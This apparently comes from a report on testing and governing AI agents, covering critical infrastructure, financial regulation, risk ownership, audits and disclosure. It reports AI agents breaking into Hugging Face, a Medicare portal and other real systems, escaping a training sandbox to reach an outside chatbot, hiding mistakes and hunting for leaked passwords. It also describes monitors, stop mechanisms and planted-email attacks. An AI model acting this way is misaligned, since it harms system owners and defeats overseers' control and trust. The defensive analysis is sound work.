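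Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit. The guidance asks the organisation that ran the agent to create a channel for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with them after an incident, but both tasks are voluntary. A business that finds an unknown agent in its systems still has to work out whose it is and whom to call, and the owner may not yet know that anything has happened.

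Guidance on responding to AI incidents may improve. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its plans include updating its general guidelines on incident response, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents.

A deploying organisation can make itself easier to reach by publishing a contact address that someone reads every day, and by identifying its agent in outgoing messages and web requests so that recipients know whom to contact. It can then run a drill that begins with a complaint from a stranger who knows only when an unwanted message arrived and which address received it. If staff need two days to match the complaint to a session, the log is missing information, and the agent may have been sending unwanted messages to other people during that time.

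## What changes in critical infrastructure

When the email assistant fails, employees can read their own mail until engineers fix it. A water plant can't stop supplying water during a repair, because homes and hospitals still need it. Its pumps, valves and chemical dosing run on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes. A mistake there can injure people or wreck equipment, and restoring a saved version of the software won't undo that harm.

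In critical infrastructure, continuous service is usually the highest priority after physical safety, so some advice that works well in an office doesn't apply. Switching off a misbehaving email agent is nearly always safe, but switching off an agent that controls a pump can cause the shortage the operator wants to prevent.

Plant equipment also slows repairs. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries point out that many plants rely on older equipment without standard data formats or modern computing. If a plant installs updates only during planned shutdowns, a repair that takes an afternoon in an office may wait months. AI can also be too slow for the process. A model that takes five seconds to answer can't control a valve that must react within a tenth of a second.

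Testing is risky too. An old controller may crash when it receives traffic its designers never expected, so a test of whether a pump can be stopped might shut down a pump that is in use. Testers therefore have to use a copy of the system for the hundreds of attempts needed to measure a low attack success rate.

### Four principles for AI in a plant

The agencies organise their advice under four principles. The last column of the table adds checks that a red team could make.

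| Principle | What operators should do | What testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn the risks, agree on responsibilities and keep staff able to work without AI | Whether staff notice a plausible but false recommendation |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Compare AI with established technology, protect plant data and question suppliers | Whether any device has an AI feature or connection that nobody listed |
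| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Assign roles, include AI in existing security work and test it thoroughly | Whether the AI causes delays or unsafe output on test equipment |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Log inputs and outputs, involve people in critical decisions and plan for AI failures | Whether the plant keeps running when the AI gives bad output or none |

The second principle matters even to operators who think they have no AI. Some suppliers now build AI into their devices, and these features may need an internet connection to work. CISA wants contracts to disclose such features and let the operator turn them off.

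The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means the physical protection of people and property. The wording stops just short of a ban, and the whole document is voluntary. The warning does not cover conventional automation, so a shutdown system that follows fixed rules can stay in use.

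Advice is harder to classify because an operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect let the model decide, even if the procedure leaves the decision to the operator. Testers can measure how readily operators accept recommendations by planting a few wrong ones in a simulator, as they would plant harmful approval requests in an office.

The agencies want testing to start on equipment built for the purpose. Early tests can be crude, which makes them quick to repeat. Later tests should use realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulated process. Software copies of controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. An AI system should move into production for further testing only after it has had enough of these tests.

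CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access back in. Where data has to reach the business network, the transfer should run one way, so that a hijacked agent there can't send a command to a pump through that link. A person operating the pump can still act on the agent's bad advice, though, and an agent that can't request a new reading may keep using an old one.

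People should therefore have an independent way to check the AI's advice. The agencies suggest training staff to use other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. Safety thresholds or readings from another sensor can trigger a human check when AI updates control logic. Because Microsoft's testers often defeated human approval, an independent reading is probably more useful than a second confirmation button.

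When the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies ask operators to set thresholds for this switch in advance and to add the new kinds of failure to their safety procedures. Manual control works only if someone still knows how to operate the plant by hand, and heavy reliance on AI can erode that skill. A useful drill is to turn the AI off without warning in a simulator and see how well the shift copes. Testers should also count false alarms as harm, because they can distract operators or stop a plant for no reason.

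### What "low-risk tasks only" means for an operator

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC advises limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also notes that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical capabilities. This describes current practice and doesn't contradict the advice, but it leaves open what an operator should do if its agents already exceed the recommended limit.

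The May guidance mainly concerns ordinary IT, and it refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. An operator can follow both by listing all its agents and applying whichever advice is stricter to each task. The table shows one way to sort the tasks.

| Task | Role for a language-model agent | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize shift reports | Can do it alone | Works on exported copies and has no route back into the plant |
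| Plan routine maintenance | Can draft the plan | An engineer approves it through the usual change process |
| Recommend a process setting | Only in a narrow range | Separate controls keep the process safe if the advice is wrong |
| Change a process setting | None | Conventional automation or an operator makes the change |
| Decide whether it is safe to keep running | None | Conventional safety systems and trained staff decide |

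This is stricter than the December principles alone, which permit some active control by AI. The stricter approach seems right for language models, since the same agencies expect them to be used mostly on business networks, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

An agent that only searches and reads engineering documents could still fail the "non-sensitive" test, because CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information among the plant data most valuable to attackers.

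Red teaming can show whether a task classified as low-risk really is. ASD's ACSC wants controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own. If testers can get the maintenance-planning agent to change a setting, the operator has misclassified its task and should remove that access before debating how often the attack succeeds.

### How STPA turns losses into constraints

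ASD's ACSC also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangers caused by how parts interact. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method, which engineers can apply to a design or a working system. A security version, STPA-Sec, covers attacks, and a related method, CAST, helps investigators find the causes of an incident.

The analysis has four steps, as Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, presents them:

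1. Define the purpose, which means naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause those actions and losses.

A loss is the harm itself. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a hazard as a system state that can lead to a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. For a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists deaths from toxic exposure as one loss and the release of the toxic chemical as the matching hazard. It also lists economic loss, for which the hazard is that the reactor can't make its product. Including production at this stage keeps the analysis from recommending a design that is safe only because the plant never runs.

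A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Failing to provide it may cause a hazard, and so may providing it. It can also come too early, too late or out of order, or it can stop too soon or continue too long. Engineers then turn each unsafe action into a constraint, usually in the form "the controller shall not give this command under these conditions".

The fourth step often leads to a controller's model of the process. Every controller acts on such a model, built from the information it receives. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in mid-air because its model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. This can happen when no component has broken and the software works exactly as designed, so a test that checks each part separately could pass.

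This suits agents because an agent forms its picture of the world from the text and data it receives. STPA also counts failures to act as dangers, which an attack success rate does not. STPA's main weaknesses are that it gives no probabilities and depends on people who know the plant well enough to identify the hazards.

### An adviser for a water plant

Suppose an agent at a water plant recommends chlorine dose changes to the operator, who decides whether to enter them. Sensors send chlorine readings to the plant's controller and the operator's screen, and a one-way link copies them to the agent every minute. The controller rejects any dose outside a fixed range, but a dose inside that range can still be wrong for the day's water.

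The losses are illness among customers and an interruption to their water supply. The hazards are that water leaves the plant with too little or too much chlorine, and that the plant cannot deliver enough safe water. The agent gives no commands, so the analysts treat its recommendation as its control action.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent stays silent while chlorine falls towards the lower limit | The agent shall recommend a higher dose when chlorine nears the lower limit |
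| Provided | The agent recommends a lower dose when chlorine is already low | The agent shall not recommend a lower dose when chlorine is near the lower limit |
| Wrong time | The agent recommends a higher dose after poorly treated water has left | The agent shall give its advice early enough for the operator to act |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps recommending a raised dose after chlorine has recovered | The agent shall withdraw the advice once chlorine has recovered |

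Testers run the agent against a simulated plant and interrupt the readings. In 12 of 60 runs, the agent keeps using the last reading and recommends a lower dose while the real chlorine level is close to the lower limit. The finding matches the second row of the table. The cause is a wrong belief about the process, and the one-way link contributes because the agent cannot request a newer reading.

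The engineers write a more precise constraint: no recommendation to lower the dose may reach the operator unless a reading less than five minutes old shows chlorine safely above the lower limit. Ordinary software between the agent and the screen checks the readings directly and enforces the constraint. Telling the agent to check the age of its data might help, but that would rely on the same agent that has just failed. The software check also blocks the recommendation if hostile text in a document has misled the agent.

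The constraint then becomes a set of tests:

- Testers interrupt the readings for different lengths of time, including just under and just over five minutes. If a forbidden recommendation appears even once, the version fails.
- They freeze the simulated sensor at a healthy value while its timestamps keep advancing. The age check will miss this fault, so the engineers need to compare the value with a second sensor.
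- They let chlorine fall while the software is withholding advice. The plant's own low-chlorine alarm has to sound without any help from the agent.
- They show operators wrong advice that the check allows and count how many look at another reading before acting.

The third test checks that the repair does not create a new danger. A filter that blocks too much is mostly a nuisance in an office, but in a plant, withholding a necessary warning can be the hazard in the first row of the table. The team should repeat the whole set of tests on realistic hardware before the check goes into use, then keep the set as a regression test for later changes to the agent, sensors or link.

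Whether this agent counts as low-risk is debatable. Chlorine dosing protects public health, and the May guidance, read strictly, would exclude advice about it. The operator's best argument is that the controller, the alarm and the check all work without the agent. If testers can defeat any of them, the operator should limit the agent to a safer task, such as planning sensor maintenance.

### Financial services already have a duty to test

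Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other large financial firms in the European Union to test their digital systems. Its most demanding exercise is threat-led penetration testing. Specialists first analyse the threats facing the particular firm, according to BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. Testers then imitate the attackers behind those threats.

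Selected firms must run such a test at least every three years, though their authority can ask for more or fewer. The test covers several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and runs on live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which apply to systemically important banks, central counterparties, the largest payment firms and certain trading venues and insurers, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified. The active attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders aren't told about it, so the test also shows whether they notice the attack.

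Testers need insurance, proven expertise, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. An external team must normally include a manager with at least five years' experience and two more people with at least two years each. Significant banks must use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must use external testers for every third test. With a test every three years, external tests could be nine years apart.

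In sharp contrast to the December principles, the European Commission accepts that live testing can crash or damage systems and expose data, and requires firms to manage that risk. For banks, the realism of live testing may justify the risk, since many can restore records and correct payments. A water company can't reverse the harm once people have drunk unsafe water. It could adopt DORA's outside supervision and its requirement for repair plans without adopting the live attacks.

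DORA's testing articles don't mention AI, but a test's scope depends on important functions and the systems that support them, so an agent that approves payments could fall within it. BaFin's non-binding *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) supports this reading by treating AI systems as network and information systems under DORA. BaFin expects stronger controls for AI in critical functions than for a closely supervised assistant that plays no part in decisions. QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk* reports that BaFin also sees a need for simulated attacks and penetration tests targeting AI-specific weaknesses.

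Even so, a bank could complete the exercise without anyone attacking its agent, because the bank proposes the scope, the authority validates it, and the rules on testers' experience concern conventional security testing. A bank that relies on an agent for a critical function should therefore name the agent in the scope and hire testers who have attacked agents before. The rules also let the bank help testers who get stuck, if the authority agrees. A bank could use this to give testers control of an agent and see what its permissions let them do.

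Three years between tests is too long for agents, because a supplier that updates its model every two months could release 18 versions in that time. DORA's other duties suit agents better. Firms must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year, and must check that they have fully addressed the weaknesses they find. The *DORA* guidance from the FMA, Austria's financial supervisor, adds tests after larger changes and incidents.

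Supervisors' latest demands have focused on criminals who use AI. Buch (2026), chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, wrote to the heads of significant banks in July. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, she asked for action plans by 31 October on matters such as fixing software flaws faster and improving monitoring, but did not ask for threat-led tests of the banks' own agents.

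### Public results from energy, water, health and transport

Operators will find little in the official guidance to compare their own success rates with. CISA includes AI red teaming in its example of how to monitor a predictive maintenance system, and ASD's ACSC recommends it for agents in general, but neither gives results from a named energy, water, health or transport operator.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents on industrial maintenance tasks, which are closer to plant work than handling an office mailbox. But they measured how many tasks agents completed under a protective design. Neither those results nor attack rates from simulated offices can show what would happen if someone attacked an agent at a working plant.

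Operators have good reason not to publish a full red-team report on a plant, since it could contain the diagrams and safety details that CISA wants them to protect. But ASD's ACSC asks organisations to share evaluation results and develop tests for new domains. A water company could tell other utilities and its suppliers which constraint failed, under what general conditions, and whether the repair held, without disclosing the plant's layout or the attack text.

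## Who owns the findings and who decides

The sample record for the office assistant has a field for a risk owner, which in many organisations would be the hardest one to fill in. The employee uses the assistant, the IT department runs it, the security team tested it and a supplier built it. Each can reasonably expect one of the others to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meanwhile the assistant keeps its access, so the organisation takes the risk without anyone having agreed to it.

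### Six decisions that need a named owner

The table lists a suggested owner for each decision in a company that uses agents. Smaller organisations will have to give one person several of these jobs, but the person who accepts a risk should not be the one who gains most from the launch.

| Decision | Owner | Evidence the owner needs | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a repair deadline | The manager whose team controls the faulty part, within limits from the head of security | The finding's rank and an estimate of the work | The agent loses the affected tool |
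| Release an agent or a new version | The executive whose department will use it | Launch tests, including what they left out | The release waits |
| Accept residual risk | The executive whose budget would bear the loss | The worst credible harm, the success rate and the restrictions in force | The earlier restriction returns |
| Allow wider autonomy | The same executive, with the head of security's agreement | Results against criteria set beforehand | The agent stays at its present level |
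| Shut the agent down | Anyone on a short list of staff, and software in the worst cases | An alert or a credible complaint | Software stops the agent after a set time |
| Restart it | An executive outside the product team | The cause, the repair and the retest | The agent stays off |

The last column probably does more good than the second, because busy people put off unpleasant decisions. If delay automatically removes a tool, the people who want it will make sure somebody decides. A water plant needs a different shutdown default, which is to return to conventional automation or manual control.

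Several people should be able to shut down the office assistant without asking for approval. If only one manager may stop it, and that manager works 45 of the week's 168 hours, nobody with that authority is at work 73% of the time. The decision to restart it should be made more slowly, by someone who has read the evidence, because a mistaken restart can repeat the original loss.

An owner also needs the power to act. A compliance officer who signs for a risk but can't remove the agent's mail tool or delay a launch can only take the blame. When a supplier controls the faulty part, the owner can't order a repair, but can set a date for the company to stop using that function.

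### Where testers report and how the arrangement fails

Testers have to work closely with the product team, which knows the system and makes most of the repairs. But if they report only to that team's manager, the person who controls their budget, their scope and the wording of their findings is also responsible for the launch date. Even a manager acting in good faith can believe that an attack is far-fetched, lower its priority and postpone the test that would have shown otherwise.

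A second reporting line, to the head of security or risk, lets testers appeal the product team's decisions, but engineers may become guarded with testers who report on them to someone else. Testers will probably keep most of the engineers' goodwill if they send every finding to the product team first and use the second line only for severe findings, missed deadlines and disputes about how findings are ranked.

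The board should see the worst thing each important agent could do, the severe findings past their deadline, every accepted risk with its owner and expiry date, and how long staff took to stop an agent in the last drill. It should also know which agents nobody has tested, but it doesn't need the full list of findings. Percentages of repaired findings can be misleading. If testers report ten severe findings a month and engineers close eight, the closure rate is 80%, but 24 severe findings are open by the end of the year. A private meeting with the lead tester once or twice a year would let directors hear what a manager's summary left out.

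A finding about a planted email may involve the mail team, the security team and the supplier, but have "engineering" entered as its owner. No individual is then responsible for meeting the deadline. The register should require one person's name before saving a severe finding, and reassign the finding when that person leaves.

Exceptions cause trouble more slowly. Suppose an executive lets the office assistant write to outside addresses for 90 days while the supplier builds an approval step. On day 91 the exception has expired, but the mail server still allows the messages. If the mail server's permission expires on the same date, someone has to ask for it again and explain why the approval step isn't ready.

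The timing of a test can also determine in advance what happens to its findings. If a company has promised customers an agent on 1 March and testing ends on 20 February, a severe finding that takes four weeks to repair forces managers to break the promise or accept the risk, and most will accept the risk. Testing would have to end by 25 January to leave four weeks for repair and one for a retest. The company could instead announce the date only after the first round of tests, though the sales team will dislike this.

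### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026, OpenAI stopped work because of what its agents did in training and testing, and the public account of those decisions is unusually detailed. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework had already assigned the formal roles. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Once a model reaches the framework's "Critical" capability level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

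On 18 August, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, tightened network access and permissions in its research systems, and began rewriting its safety rules.

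The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent on a training task involving search found a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

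Detection was fast, but stopping the job took hours. The timeline doesn't show whether staff spent those hours deciding to stop it or trying to make it stop. The two delays need different remedies, because a faster switch would shorten only the second.

The changes OpenAI described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* address both. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It has decided in advance that if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, software stops the job and calls the security team. For other cases, a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the halt happens in the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the central system fails, model output stops too.

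An agent making one tool call every two seconds could still make about 17 calls in 35 seconds. Halting the model that quickly is far better than taking two and a half hours, but it doesn't undo anything the model has already done.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before public release. Once staff are using it, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls the move to staff use a major change in risk, which seems right for any agent that works with real accounts, although many companies treat a pilot among employees as a safe trial.

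The reviews are meant to rest on safety cases, structured arguments that use evidence to show why a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them too. In September OpenAI wanted to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". An organisation can adopt the useful part with little work. For the office assistant, it could write one page containing the claim that no outsider can obtain client files through the assistant, the tests and limits that support the claim, and the result that would disprove it.

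OpenAI still writes the rules, conducts the reviews and decides whether it has passed them. Its board has some legal reason to be strict. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware oblige directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. That duty will have little effect if the relevant findings never reach the directors.

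### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic made the opposite choice in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to its 186-page risk report.

METR then reviewed the part of that report about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a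 higher risk. This matters for Anthropic's decision not to pause, because safety that depends on limited capabilities may disappear with the next model, even if every safeguard is still in place.

The review also shows that an outsider with access to unpublished material can reach conclusions that the public cannot. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

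However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the argument followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. That is reassuring about this review, but it does not guarantee the same for future ones.

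Other reviews by METR show the same strengths and limits. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one of the company's models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared later. In November, METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A headline such as "outside experts agree that risk is low" would be accurate in all three cases but would leave out the most useful findings.

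By November METR had much deeper access, but it faced a new limit on what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

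### Independence, access and expertise

External auditors have less to lose by reporting a serious fault than employees, who may have to tell a manager that the launch should wait. Auditors' requests for records can also lead a company to problems it missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this led it to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

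*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has about 35 employees, has close social ties to the industry, accepts free use of AI models although it refuses cash, and can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The article is openly hostile and doesn't show that these ties changed any conclusion, and METR's reviews have not been flattering. But the article is right that METR's access can be revoked. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes.

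Arrangements with similar names can also give outside assessors quite different access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team in October, and that it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic evidently kept the right to remove confidential details. OpenAI followed in November, bringing in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

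Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of that. Only two of the four groups appear to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standard for such work exists yet and that it expects to deepen the access. The approved list is still a weakness, because the employee with the most worrying information may be someone nobody thought to include.

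Full independence also has drawbacks. An auditor with no connection to AI companies may not know what a good attack looks like, and a company that fears leaks will show an outsider less. An ordinary business can reduce these problems by dividing the work between a conventional auditor, who checks that severe findings had owners, exceptions ended on time and tests came before the launch decision, and a specialist, who judges whether the attacks were any good. Both should have fixed-term contracts with the board rather than the product team, and the right to say publicly or to customers whether anyone removed material from their report.

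### What a deployer can demand from a supplier

A company that buys its agent depends on findings that someone else holds, so much of its authority has to come from the contract.

| Term | What to ask for | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Results for the version on sale, with the kinds of attack, number of attempts and safeguards in use | A certificate for an older version, or one average |
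| Notice of changes | Warning before the model, instructions or tools change, and time on the old version to retest | A right to update the service at any time |
| Permission to test | Written consent to attack the customer's own copy, including from any hosting company | A ban on all "interference" with the service |
| Incident notice | A first warning within, say, 72 hours of a suspicion, then updates, and preserved logs | A deadline that starts when the investigation ends |
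| Repair | Deadlines that depend on severity, and a right to leave if the supplier misses them | "Reasonable efforts" |

ETSI EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, supports several of these demands. Under it, developers are expected to share test findings with the organisations that operate their systems, treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests, and help operators prepare for model changes, for example with early access. Attaching the standard to the contract is easier for a buyer than drafting every term.

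A small company probably can't negotiate with a large supplier, but it can compare standard terms before buying and give an agent less access if its supplier promises less. If the supplier may change the model without warning, the office assistant shouldn't have any permission that is safe only because the current model resists attacks. The company should check the terms on testing with particular care, because the supplier's abuse systems can't distinguish a customer's red team from a criminal and may close the account during the exercise.

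The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows the risks of late notice. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements can be right, because for about three months the people responsible for the portal had no reason to look for the weakness the agent had used, and someone with worse intentions could have found it too. An organisation that keeps its access logs for 90 days might have deleted the evidence by the time the warning arrived.

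Contract terms protect only the parties to a contract, and the owner of a breached system may have no agreement with whoever ran the agent. Governments can fill that gap with a legal duty. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* described similar powers that Australia was considering in December 2025, which would make outside organisations report quickly when they lose data that includes government identifiers.

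A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also does little good if the supplier discovers the incident late. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing sources, that OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack until well after others had contained it. A customer should ask how the supplier looks for incidents, how long it keeps its logs and how fast it will report what it finds. The same questions apply to the supplier's own contractors. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, where a configuration error had connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet.

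### Publishing findings

Publishing red-team findings lets one organisation learn from another's failures. This is particularly valuable for agents because so many of them use the same few models and tools, but attackers benefit for the same reason. A company that fixes its own agent before publishing may still expose many others that have the same flaw.

OpenAI has moved towards disclosure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process in which any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders. The newly disclosed incidents include models that hid mistakes, searched for leaked passwords to other services and uploaded files to public websites. Other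 companies can check their own logs for similar behaviour, and the descriptions would be of little help to an attacker.

Complex cases that involve third parties will usually take longer than 12 days. There are good reasons for that, since the other party may need time to repair its systems, but outsiders also have the most at stake in these cases. A company should separate the private warning from the public account and send the warning at once, even when it knows very little.

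Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the supplier a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. Nobody can fully fix an agent's tendency to follow hostile instructions, so waiting for a full fix before publishing could keep some findings secret indefinitely. A fixed publication date works better, as long as only the affected suppliers and trusted testers have the working attack text.

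Companies may keep findings secret for reasons other than fear of attackers. Anthropic removed information from METR's November assessment to keep it from competitors, and other companies worry about embarrassment or lawsuits. Those concerns may be legitimate, but the company should name them and not cite "security reasons" for leaving out something like a missed deadline.

### Who has to test

Very few organisations have a general legal duty to attack their own agents. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it. The EU AI Act is binding law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September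 2026.

| Framework | What it asks about adversarial testing | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Evaluate and document security, and involve assessors who did not build the system; the 2024 supplement recommends red teaming | Nobody, unless a contract or agency requires it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Test security before release and deployment, preferably with independent testers | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract |
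| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risks, verify the system and audit the process; no specific demand for red teaming | Organisations that seek certification or agree to it in a contract |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Carry out and document adversarial testing | Developers of models with "systemic risk", since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Protect against data poisoning, manipulated inputs and similar attacks | Mainly the companies that supply the systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
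| White House Accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Six companies, voluntarily |

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

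The office assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require its owner to red-team it. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, and the chlorine adviser might be too if it served as a safety component of the water supply. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Some sectors, such as EU banking, have their own testing duties.

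The two management frameworks demand little of testing, but they are more useful on who decides. ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the remaining risk. NIST's framework calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and for someone to be clearly responsible for switching off a system that misbehaves. A company can hold a certificate and still have a badly tested agent, since managers can follow the approval process and still accept a weak test. But an auditor who asks for the name of the person who accepted each risk will quickly find out whether the company actually follows the process.

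Laws aimed at developers also have gaps around internal use. The framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU Act covers its released models, but only some risks from models it uses internally. Yet the Hugging Face attack began during a company's own evaluation, before any release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* now proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

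The Accord may have quicker effects than any of these laws. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This order is a little odd, because the companies will have chosen their auditors a month before it is settled what the auditors should check. The first reports may therefore be hard to compare, since their contents may depend largely on what each company was willing to show.

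On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If courts accept that argument, red-team findings could become important evidence in such cases. They would help the plaintiff if they showed that a company knew of a weakness and launched anyway. The company could defend itself with records of prompt repairs and reasoned decisions.

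Some lawyers may conclude that not writing findings down, or not testing, is safer. That would be risky, since a court could also ask why a company gave an agent wide access without testing it. The case concerns a developer's own experiment, so even a clear ruling might not settle much for a business whose purchased assistant emails a client's contract to a stranger. Until courts decide such cases, that business will have to rely on its supplier contract, its insurance and a dated record of who accepted the risk and why.
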